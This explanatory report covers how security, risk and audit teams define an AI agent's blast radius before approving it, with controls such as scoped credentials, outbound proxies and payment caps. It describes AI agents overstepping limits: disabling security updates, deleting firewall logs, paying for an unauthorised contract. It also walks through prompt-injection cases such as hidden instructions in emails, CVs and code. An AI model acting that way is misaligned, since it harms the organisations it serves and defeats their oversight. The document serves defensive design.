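# Why security and risk teams withhold production approval from AI agents until their blast radius is defined

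## What blast radius means for an AI agent and who decides on approval

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited or no human oversight. Companies use agents to handle customer cases, invoices, code and system outages. Someone in the organisation usually has to grant production approval before an agent touches live systems, real data or real money. Approvers increasingly ask about the agent's blast radius, which is how much harm it could do if it makes a mistake, if someone manipulates it, or if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its users intended.

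Companies that make agents now include the question in their guidance to customers. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, includes it in the short list that the company's security team works through for each proposed agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) includes it in a checklist for deciding which agents are ready for production. Both companies sell agents and want customers to approve them, so the question is harder to dismiss as excessive caution.

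### What an agent can do

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model joined to tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a database query, a payment service or a web browser. Software called the harness connects the model to its tools. The agent works in a loop, and nobody has to approve each turn. The model reads the task and writes out an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model chooses the next action.

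Most business systems require a program to present a credential, such as a password, key or temporary token, before letting it in. An agent's credentials therefore largely determine what it can do, regardless of its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can see all meeting data when it needs only the meetings of the person asking.

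OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoices. The employee checks an invoice against the purchase order, notices anything odd, and decides whether to pay or ask. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent reads the invoice and related correspondence and chooses how to proceed. Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior, and the software stops. The agent may treat the renewal as part of its job and pay. The company may well permit payments of that size to that vendor, so no payment rule would stop the agent, even though nobody in the company decided to sign a contract.

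Access rules written for other software miss this gap between what a credential permits and what somebody authorised. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent may use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. A rule about the permission alone treats both uses the same way.

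### Prompt injection

Agents can go wrong without an attacker. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require reboots. Outsiders can also steer agents. Their best-known method is prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

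The method works because a language model receives everything, including the user's request, customer emails and web pages, as one stream of text. Shi and colleagues explain that this blurs the line between text that instructs the model and text that the model is only meant to process. An attacker doesn't need a password to exploit this, because the agent already has one. The attacker can put a command in a phishing email, and an email-monitoring agent that opens it may download malware.

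Newer models resist prompt injection better, and Clinton reports that success rates keep falling, though not to zero. Meanwhile, attempts are increasing. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study that found a 32 per cent increase in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure counts injections placed on pages, so it doesn't measure how many agents have followed one.

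The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent has access to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that uses an agent for procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent. Reviewers who rated each component separately would probably have passed the tool as low-risk, because the damage came from the agent's access rather than the tool itself.

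### Where the term comes from

A reviewer who cannot rule out a bad action can still ask how far it would spread. Engineers who run large computer networks were asking this before language-model agents existed. They took their phrase from explosives, where the blast radius is the distance within which an explosion does damage. (The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends "extent" or "affected components" instead, because of the military origin and because many people in IT do not know the term.)

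By 2019 the phrase "blast radius" was current in chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running service to learn whether the rest keeps working. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) lists the ways Netflix limited the blast radius of these tests, including a rule that all the tests running at once could together affect at most 5 per cent of traffic in any one region. According to the blog post *Blast Radius* (2021), Peter DeSantis of Amazon applied the phrase to batteries in December 2020. A backup power system big enough to need its own room puts a lot of equipment at risk when it fails, so Amazon had put a small unit in each rack.

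Security engineers used "blast radius" in much the same way, but for damage caused by an intruder rather than a fault. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) compare limiting this damage to dividing a ship into compartments so that it doesn't sink when damaged. Google, where they developed these practices, separates its services by role. If photos and text chats run under different identities, an intruder who steals one identity does not also get the other service's data.

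*Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD* (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a network controller's blast radius as the fraction of customer or other top-priority traffic at risk if the controller fails. Microsoft had used a central controller to set routes across its whole long-distance network until three faults in a row caused a worldwide outage. Its engineers concluded that some bugs would always get past testing, so they should limit how much a bug could take down. They divided the network into slices, each with its own controller, which reduced the risk of traffic loss from a controller failure by 60 per cent.

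Reviewers of agents have adopted that reasoning, but an agent's blast radius is harder to calculate. Lost traffic is measured in one unit, and Microsoft's engineers knew exactly which routers each controller could program. A single agent might read a medical file, email a supplier and commit the company to a contract, and there is no obvious unit for adding up the effects.

### Three measures, and one agent

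OpenAI splits blast radius into three measures. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data, systems and outside destinations it can reach and the actions it can take. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with security controls in force. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision, such as a manager's approval.

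The company's own example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to someone outside the organisation. If the organisation requires a person to approve every message before it goes out, the reachable surface stays the same, since the agent still reads the same records and writes the same drafts. But the maximum completed effect is smaller, because the agent can no longer send a customer a message by itself.

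Approving drafts shrinks the effective blast radius less than one might expect. The agent has already read the records before anyone reviews the draft, and approval does not block other ways for data to leave. If the same agent could also open web pages, for instance, an injected instruction in a customer's message might lead it to put account details into the address of a page that the attacker controls. The approver would see nothing, because no draft would be involved. For such an agent, the maximum completed effect is a leak through web access, which the approval step does not prevent.

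OpenAI advises limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send. An agent that can open only the case it is working on, and can send data only to the approval queue, can expose little information and only to few recipients.

### Reach, or the harm that remains

Elsewhere, people use "blast radius" both for what an agent can reach and for the harm that remains after controls, often without saying which they mean. Open Measure's *Blast Radius (Dictionary Entry)* defines it as the full set of an entity's privileges, including hidden ones and those it can acquire through other accounts. Under that definition, requiring approval before an agent sends anything would not reduce its blast radius, because its privileges would stay the same. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also treats blast radius as reach, counted in records, accounts,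 systems or dollars, and keeps the probability and severity of harm as separate factors.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), by contrast, treats the blast radius as what gets past the controls. An agent operates within nested limits, from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) to a budget cap, and tightening them shrinks the blast radius. Formal models add other variants. For example, *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses reachable services weighted by their traffic, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a ceiling that an agent uses up as it acts.

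Individual authors also switch between the two meanings. Clinton calculates blast radius as scope times severity and asks whether a compromise would expose one file or the whole organisation, which is mainly a question of reach. The worked example is an Anthropic agent that reads production logs, runs an incident channel in the company's chat system and drafts the report afterwards. Here the blast radius is the worst outcome the team could think of with the limits in place, which was some mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that was already locked down.

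OpenAI's guide is also slightly inconsistent. It first defines effective blast radius as the harm still "possible" after controls and, a page later, as the "plausible" scope and severity of that harm. The difference matters because a reviewer who wants the worst possible outcome and a project team that supplies the worst plausible one will disagree about whether the team has defined the blast radius.

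Some disputes over approval arise only because the two sides, both correct, are using different measures of blast radius. For example, a security architect looks at the customer-case agent's credentials and objects that it can reach every customer record. The team that built it replies that no message leaves without approval. Similarly, "the blast radius is undefined" can mean that nobody has listed what the agent can reach, which calls for an inventory, or that nobody has shown that the controls work, which calls for tests.

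Better vocabulary would not end the argument, because people also disagree about what counts as a control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which the same access reached both the primary data and the data needed to recover it. Jarmak observes that a warning in an agent's instructions removes none of its capabilities. OpenAI also holds that instructions may guide an agent, but containment has to come from independent controls outside the agent that work even when it misbehaves. On this view, if written instructions are an agent's only limits, its effective blast radius is as large as its reachable surface allows.

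### Who can refuse

Several people can object to a launch. A security architect, who designs the organisation's technical defences, can refuse the agent access to systems and credentials. A risk manager can refuse to let the organisation accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after controls. A named person with the authority to do so must accept or reject that risk. An auditor, who examines the evidence that controls exist and work, can refuse to give a clean report. An insurer can refuse to cover the losses. Only the architect's refusal technically blocks the agent. If the others refuse, the organisation may still be able to switch the agent on, but with a risk that nobody has accepted, an adverse audit finding or uninsured losses.

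## Security architects: show the outside limit first

A security architect who connects an agent to a company's systems can't rely on the agent's instructions to limit the damage, because something the agent reads may override them. Until the project team can show a limit outside the agent, nobody knows how much access the architect would be granting.

### Why instructions cannot be the limit

Web programmers faced a similar problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into the boxes on web pages and careless websites ran them. Programmers now prevent this by sending the website's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next fragment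 of text from everything before it. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, for example, a candidate can hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. On this view, reviewers should assume that a successful prompt injection lets an attacker do anything the agent's tools allow. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

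This is a strong argument for refusing approval because it doesn't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. The architect lists the agent's tools, assumes an attacker controls them, and asks what would stop the attacker, given that the agent's instructions would not.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, so an architect shouldn't base a refusal on old failure rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports figures from July 2026 in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

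A low attack success rate still doesn't give the architect a limit. Attackers can keep trying. A single attempt against Sol worked 3.1 per cent of the time, and the 15 attempts made success more than six times as likely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through the chat itself. Agents spend much of their time reading such material.

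A success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack causes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the chance of a failure, which better models have reduced, from the damage a failure could do, which grows as companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If a new model halves the chance of a successful attack but its owner gives it enough access to triple the potential damage, the expected loss rises by half. Anthropic's model did best in the July tests, but the company still holds that defences inside the model will never be fully effective, and it limits the agent's environment first.

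### The two companies' questions

OpenAI asks five questions about a proposed agent's blast radius, and Anthropic's security team asks four. Neither company publishes a pass mark. Clinton gives one outcome, that reviewers should move quickly if an agent takes in nothing an outsider could write, and OpenAI gives none. The outcomes in the table are inferences from the controls both companies recommend.

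| Subject | OpenAI asks | Anthropic asks | Refuse | Approve with conditions | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which low-trust inputs can sway the agent's plan or choice of tools? | What untrusted content does it take in? | Nobody has traced the inputs | Outsiders can write some inputs, but an outside control limits the result | Outsiders can write none of them, and the other answers hold up |
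| Reach and actions | What can it read, change and do? Which systems, credentials and destinations can it reach? | What can it do, and on whose behalf? | Nobody has an inventory, or the agent shares an administrator's account | The team can cut its access to what the task needs | It has its own identity and only the access the task needs |
| Consequences | Which outcomes are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect? | What are the scope and severity if it is misaligned? | It can complete a serious, irreversible action alone | Someone else must approve such actions | The worst outcome is small and reversible |
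| Outside limit | What independent boundary caps the effect of a mistake or manipulation? | No separate question | Only its instructions limit it | A boundary exists, but the team still has to test it | Tests show that the boundary holds |
| Visibility | Part of the question on consequences | Can the security team tell the agent's actions from a user's, and see them in its monitoring system? | Nobody could reconstruct what it did | Logs exist but don't reach the security team | Every action reaches the security team |

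The biggest difference is over untrusted content. Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero when there is no untrusted content, as with Anthropic's incident-response agent. That is too generous as a general rule, because an agent can misread its task without any attacker, like the one that turned off security updates to keep a system running. OpenAI's question about an independent boundary covers both attacks and mistakes, since the boundary has to hold whatever caused the bad action.

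Anthropic's list is stronger on identity. Clinton is comfortable with an agent that has its own narrow account, and with one that works for an employee who is at the keyboard and accountable for the result. The difficult case is an agent that uses an employee's identity in systems the employee isn't watching. If it does something wrong there, the organisation may not be able to tell who was responsible.

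Both companies sell agents, and this shapes their advice. Clinton states each control first as a general requirement and then as a feature of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, so a buyer who copied the requirements into a tender would be describing Anthropic's product. The controls may still be right, and David C, writing for a government agency, also prefers limits that don't rely on a model. But neither company's questions lead a reviewer to conclude that a language model is unsuitable for the job. Clinton tells reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve, but such conditions may not exist.

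### Controls that set a limit

Task-scoped authority gives an agent only the access one task needs, and only until the task ends. In the design OpenAI describes, an employee's request creates a task with its own token, which identifies the employee and the running agent and states what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works on one system for one kind of action. If the agent strays from the task, it has no credential for what it tries to do.

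The time limit matters as much as the scope. Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* describes a finance agent that reconciled invoices and summarised contracts. The employee who had set it up left the company, but the permission stayed active, and the agent went on reading suppliers' bank details. Nothing looked suspicious, because the token was valid and each system was configured to trust it.

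A team can also take an action away from the agent altogether. Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tool list, since an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The architect then has to look for other routes to the same result because, as Clinton concedes, an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could delete the database that way. OpenAI warns that an update can also add a write action to a connection that was read-only when the architect approved it, and advises blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

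Limits on outbound traffic help prevent leaks. Everything the agent sends passes through a proxy, a gateway that the agent can't reconfigure and that allows only requests to approved destinations. An injected instruction may still cause the agent to gather customer records, but the proxy blocks the agent from sending them to the attacker. Clinton considers these limits the strongest control against prompt injection.

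How well an outside limit works depends on what the approved destinations can do. Anthropic learned from an outside researcher's report that files could leave Claude Cowork through an approved address, because the service there also accepted uploads to other customers' accounts. The company now thinks of approving an address as granting every function available through it. An architect should ask who owns each destination and what an outsider could do there.

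Credentials can stay outside the agent's environment. In Claude Cowork's remote sessions, the agent runs in a temporary sandbox, and a proxy adds the real credential to each outgoing request. An attacker who takes over the sandbox finds no real credentials to steal. The attacker could still send requests through the proxy while the session lasts, so the architect also needs to limit which requests the proxy accepts.

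For the most serious actions, OpenAI recommends placing the control as close as possible to the system the action would affect. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and instructions hidden in the code direct the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may try, but the code repository rejects both changes. The agent can propose a fix but can't merge it. These limits hold even if an attacker has complete control of the agent, because the repository enforces them.

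Asking a person to approve every action works less well. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests mounted. The high approval rate could mean that most requests were harmless, but it also leaves reviewers with little practice at saying no. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* suggests using fixed rules to block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that people review only the rest. OpenAI adds that reviewers should see the proposed effect, the system involved and the destination, because the name of a familiar tool reveals little.

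Some of these controls make it harder to monitor the agent. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contained the agent also blocked the monitoring software. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring. An architect may therefore have to choose between a tighter limit and better monitoring, and the tighter limit is usually the better choice for actions that nobody can undo.

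### Permissions in combination

Permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together, as when the customer-case agent could read records and open web pages. OpenAI therefore tells reviewers to test permissions in combination. This quickly becomes a lot of work, because an agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and longer sequences add more.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a shortcut. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

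- It processes input that outsiders could have written.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, an attacker sends an email assistant a spam message with instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

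The rule helps an architect spot agents to refuse in their current form, but it is a much weaker reason to approve one. Meta intends it for the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change production systems. That agent satisfies the rule but could still take down a service by mistake.

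The rule leaves another gap because it covers only one session at a time. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly keep memories and files between sessions, and that an injection stored there comes back each time the agent starts. An agent could pick up an instruction while browsing the web without access to private data, then act on it the next day, when it can read private data but can't browse. Each session would satisfy the rule. To close the gap, the architect has to treat stored memory as untrusted input whenever an earlier session could have written to it.

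### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners in the May 2026 guidance represent the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five countries. They do not sell agents, and they are stricter than OpenAI or Anthropic about which tasks agents should do. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access.

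The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. Design and configuration risks include permissions that a system checks only at start-up. In one scenario, an attacker takes over the scheduling component of a customer-support agent, exploits the agent's stored permissions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Behaviour risks cover agents that misread a goal, deceive people or follow a harmful request. For example, an agent that installs software updates also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to and its permissions allowed it.

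Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, for example when one agent accepts another's error as fact. Accountability risks arise when several agents share a job and nobody can tell which decision led to a wrong payment. An architect who looks only at each agent's permissions will miss many of these risks, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend analysing the people, agents and tools as one system.

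They also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Until security practices and tests mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Given two designs that do the same job, an architect following this advice would pick the one whose actions the organisation can undo, even if it is slower.

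This supports refusing broad access but doesn't require a complete account of the worst case. The agencies accept that unpredictable behaviour makes the risks difficult to assess fully before deployment, and they recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding in steps. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, which fits poorly with their own restriction to low-risk work. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, left that restriction out of the recommendations it listed when announcing the guidance, so people who read only the announcement may not know about it.

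### The invoice agent, from request to decision

OpenAI describes its invoice agent but doesn't say whether a reviewer should approve it. Suppose an accounts department asks an architect to let the agent read suppliers' invoices and letters, match the invoices to purchase orders and pay them. The department proposes two limits in the payment system: a list of approved suppliers and a maximum of £5,000 per payment.

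Suppliers write the invoices, so outsiders can put instructions in front of the agent. It can also see bank details and send money. It therefore has all three of Meta's properties and shouldn't run unsupervised. The limit on each payment doesn't cap the total, since 200 payments of £5,000 in a day would come to £1 million.

The payment to renew the document-signing subscription would pass both proposed limits even though nobody authorised the contract. The supplier is approved and the amount is below the maximum. The agent might renew the subscription after reading only honest correspondence, so blocking malicious invoices wouldn't help. The payment system needs to check whether the payment belongs to the agent's task, which neither limit does.

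The architect should therefore refuse the request as it stands and set conditions. The payment system should accept the agent's payments only if they match an invoice that a person has approved, an existing purchase order and the bank account on file. The renewal has no purchase order, so the system would stop it and refer it to someone authorized to sign contracts.

The agent must also lose the ability to create purchase orders or edit supplier records. Otherwise it could create a purchase order for the renewal, and the payment would match it. If customers can renew on the document-signing company's website, the agent must not be able to log in there either. The payment system should cap the agent's total payments at, say, £50,000 a day, and a person should check the day's payments before the cap resets.

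Before launch, the team should test these limits with an invoice that contains hidden instructions and with a subscription that is about to lapse. If the agent declines to make the forbidden payment, the team still won't know whether the payment system would have blocked it. The team should therefore also submit the payment themselves, using the agent's credential, and confirm that the system rejects it.

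If it does, the architect can approve the agent for routine invoices. The agent may still pay an approved invoice at the wrong time or twice, and could lose up to £50,000 before anyone checks. The architect can tell the company that limit, but someone else has to decide whether the company can accept the loss.

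## Risk managers and auditors: a named person must accept the risk, and the limit must be provable

With the architect's conditions in place, the invoice agent could still lose up to £50,000 before anyone checks its payments. A risk manager has to find out whether the company can accept that loss and who has the authority to accept it. An auditor will later want proof that the £50,000 limit was enforced.

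### From a worst case to a signature

The risk manager starts with inherent risk, the harm the agent could do without any controls. With no limits in the payment system, the invoice agent could empty the account it pays from. The daily cap brings the residual risk down to £50,000. Both figures are worth recording because the gap between them shows how heavily the company relies on the cap.

The risk manager then compares the residual risk with the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the most harm of a given kind that its board will accept. (Risk appetite is broader and describes how much risk the board wants to take in pursuit of the organisation's goals.) If the board has decided that no single failure in payments may cost more than £100,000, the agent's £50,000 is within tolerance.

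Someone still has to accept the risk. Companies usually let more senior people accept larger risks, so a head of department might accept up to £25,000 and the finance director up to £100,000. The finance director would then have to sign for an agent that could lose £40,000. If the agent later loses that much, everyone knows who decided that the company could bear it.

Without the daily cap, the £5,000 limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, so the risk manager has no maximum loss to compare with the board's £100,000. The risk manager also can't tell who should sign, since that depends on the size of the risk. The finance director could sign anyway, but would then be accepting a loss of any size, which the board never authorised.

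An estimate of how likely the loss is can't replace a cap, because for a new agent it is little better than a guess. Suppose losses are capped at £50,000 a day, and the finance director expects the agent to lose the full amount once in five years, an average of £10,000 a year. If the loss comes ten times as often, the average rises to £100,000 a year, but no single day costs more than £50,000 and the company can withdraw the agent after the first loss. Without the cap, the company could make the same bad guess and lose more than its tolerance on the first day.

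The stated maximum loss can be an overestimate, because a company that can accept losing £50,000 can accept losing less.

The invoice agent can also see suppliers' bank details, so it could do harm beyond losing money. Risk managers can set a separate tolerance for each kind of harm, such as money lost, personal records exposed or hours of lost service, rather than adding unlike harms together. The finance director's signature accepting a £50,000 loss doesn't cover a leak of 3,000 suppliers' bank details, which needs its own limit and perhaps another person's signature. If the board's tolerance for a harm is zero, a cap won't help, and the team has to remove the access that makes the harm possible.

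Acceptance of a risk can also go out of date. Clinton warns that a risk register, the list of an organisation's risks and their owners, can't govern agents if people review it only once a quarter. In November 2025 Anthropic moved its own incident-response agent to a newer model without changing the agent's tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent asked a second agent to write a code fix, which it had never done before. A person still reviewed the code before it went live, but whoever had accepted the risk had accepted it for an agent that didn't delegate code fixes.

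### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) is one way to record these decisions. Zeltser designed it for agents that do security work and presents it in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. The matrix is a table with one row for each job in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse.

The first column names the job, and the second sets the agent's autonomy. Zeltser separates five kinds of action (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each its own level:

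- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the agent acts, but only after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest increase in authority, because the agent can then act without anyone approving each action.

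The remaining columns cover who answers for the agent, where a person can intervene, what harm remains, and what would reopen the decision. The table has a row filled in for Zeltser's main example, an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. The quarantine and the trigger of two wrong removals come from Zeltser. The job titles, the dates and some of the autonomy levels are illustrative.

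| Column | What it records | Entry for the phishing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | The agent's job | Remove phishing messages from staff mailboxes |
| Autonomy | How independently it may take each kind of action | Read mail: Independent. Move mail to quarantine: Supervised. Delete mail permanently: Manual |
| Accountable person | Who answers for its actions | Head of security operations |
| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action | An analyst approves each removal, and an administrator can restore mail from quarantine |
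| Residual risk | The harm that remains, and the safeguard that limits it | Staff miss a genuine message until someone restores it. The quarantine keeps mail for 30 days |
| Reevaluation trigger | What reopens the decision, and when it expires | Two genuine messages removed in a quarter, a new model or version, or 31 March 2027 at the latest |

The quarantine matters most here because an administrator can restore a genuine message from it, whereas permanent deletion may destroy the message. Zeltser would therefore let the agent handle routine removals alone once it has a good record.

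The residual risk column requires a description of the harm, but not an amount or a comparison with the organisation's tolerance. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent mistakes them for phishing. It could quarantine them in 4,000 mailboxes within minutes, and the entry in the table would still be accurate. The trigger would reopen the decision only after the damage was done. If the mail system capped the agent at 100 removals an hour, the accountable person would have a limit to accept.

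The trigger also relies on somebody noticing wrong removals. People don't usually report an email they never saw, so the count will be too low unless an analyst regularly checks a sample of the quarantine.

Reading mail is also riskier than the Independent level suggests. An agent that hunts for phishing reads messages written by attackers, so it will encounter more prompt injections than most agents. Zeltser acknowledges that a wrong read can expose data. The row should therefore prohibit all sending, because an injected message could otherwise make the agent leak data from any mailbox.

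### What financial supervisors require

Most organisations can choose whether to name an owner for each risk, but banks and insurers in Australia and the UK have much less choice. An Australian case that did not involve AI shows why their supervisors insist on named owners.

Bendigo and Adelaide Bank ran a network of smaller lenders called Alliance Bank. According to Mondaq's *APRA Targets Cyber Governance Failures*, in August 2022 the bank changed its chief technology officer's formal responsibilities to exclude Alliance Bank's IT operations. For the next year, no accountable executive was responsible for those operations. Earlier reviews had found weak password rules and other problems. Staff had logged the findings in a tracking tool, but nobody took them to management or assessed them against the bank's operational risk framework.

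In March 2023 an attacker got into about 257 customer accounts at Bendigo and Adelaide Bank and made 286 unauthorised transactions worth about A$490,000, according to APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026). The bank reimbursed the customers but failed to recover about A$140,000. In November 2026 it received a penalty of A$8 million (Martin, 2026, *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach*), more than 50 times the unrecovered loss. The penalty was for weak controls and poor testing as well as the missing owner. But the bank and its regulator agreed that the missing owner helped the attack go undetected, according to MinterEllison's *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank*.

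The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, brought the case under the Banking Executive Accountability Regime. The Financial Accountability Regime has since replaced it. Under the newer regime, an instrument from the securities regulator, ASIC (2024), lists technology management among a bank's key functions and ties each function to an accountable person with senior executive responsibility for it. APRA's standards on operational risk (CPS 230) and information security (CPS 234) are also in force. These duties apply whether or not a system uses AI.

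APRA (2026) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, then set out its expectations for AI in an April letter. It expects boards to keep their AI strategy within the firm's risk appetite and tolerance, and to define in advance what will trigger action when a system misbehaves. It also expects firms to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, assign a clear owner at each stage from design to retirement, and involve people in high-risk decisions. Many of the firms it examined relied on policies or after-the-fact checks to control staff use of unapproved AI tools, when technical restrictions could have prevented it.

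When APRA published the letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", although it will consider enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks. The letter also doesn't require firms to state the maximum harm each agent could do, but without a figure like that, a board would struggle to show that an agent was within its risk tolerance.

The UK puts more weight on the individual. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime dates to 2016, and Parliament wrote detailed duties into law because confidence in regulators was low after the financial crisis. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. That duty is in force and covers breaches that involve AI.

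The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the regime with the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, applied it to agents in November 2026. Firms must be able to show that they understand a system's autonomy, its risks and the controls it needs "in real time and in stress situations", according to the guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the agent. The FCA can fine firms and ban individuals from regulated work.

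A month earlier, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) had collected examples of good and poor practice. Good practice included a clear risk appetite to guide where firms use AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

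These examples add no new rules either. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the examples reveal little about what regulators expect (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). His complaint is fair about the size of a risk, because senior managers know they must take reasonable steps, but the firm has to decide for itself how much harm is too much. A written worst case gives the manager evidence of what they knew and why they approved the agent, though it could also be used against them if the figure was careless.

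Two further UK measures were pending in late November 2026. The FCA and the Bank of England were consulting on cyber guidance, which A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes as clarifying existing requirements. The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If so, a firm may have to report an agent's attempt at a serious forbidden action even if a control stopped it, and the firm would need a record of the attempt to do so.

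### Whether the limit held all year

The finance director accepted a loss of £50,000 on the understanding that the daily cap works. An auditor asks whether the cap worked every day of the audit period.

Suppose the payments team raises the cap from £50,000 to £500,000 for three busy days in June and then restores it. An auditor who checked the setting only in January and December would see £50,000 both times. But for those three days, the company ran ten times the risk that the finance director had accepted, and more than the board's tolerance allowed. This would still be an audit finding even if the agent paid every invoice correctly in June.

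The auditor therefore needs several kinds of evidence:

- An inventory of agents, with each agent's owner and credentials. The auditor should compare it with the credentials the company has actually issued, because project teams forget agents.
- Authorisation records that show who approved the agent, who accepted the residual risk, and for what limit. The dates matter, since a signature from the week after launch means that the agent ran without one.
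- Records of blocked attempts, which show the limit working. A year with none could mean that the agent never tried to exceed the cap or that the logging had failed.
- Dated tests, which can settle that doubt. The best are forbidden payments that the team submitted with the agent's own credential during the year.
- Change reviews, which show who altered the cap, the model, the tools or the permissions, and who checked the change first. These would have exposed the three days in June.

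Firms often lack these records. The FCA found that some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. In Australia, APRA and ASIC want firms to record decisions, tests and repairs as they happen, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI*. A test report written just before an audit proves little about earlier months.

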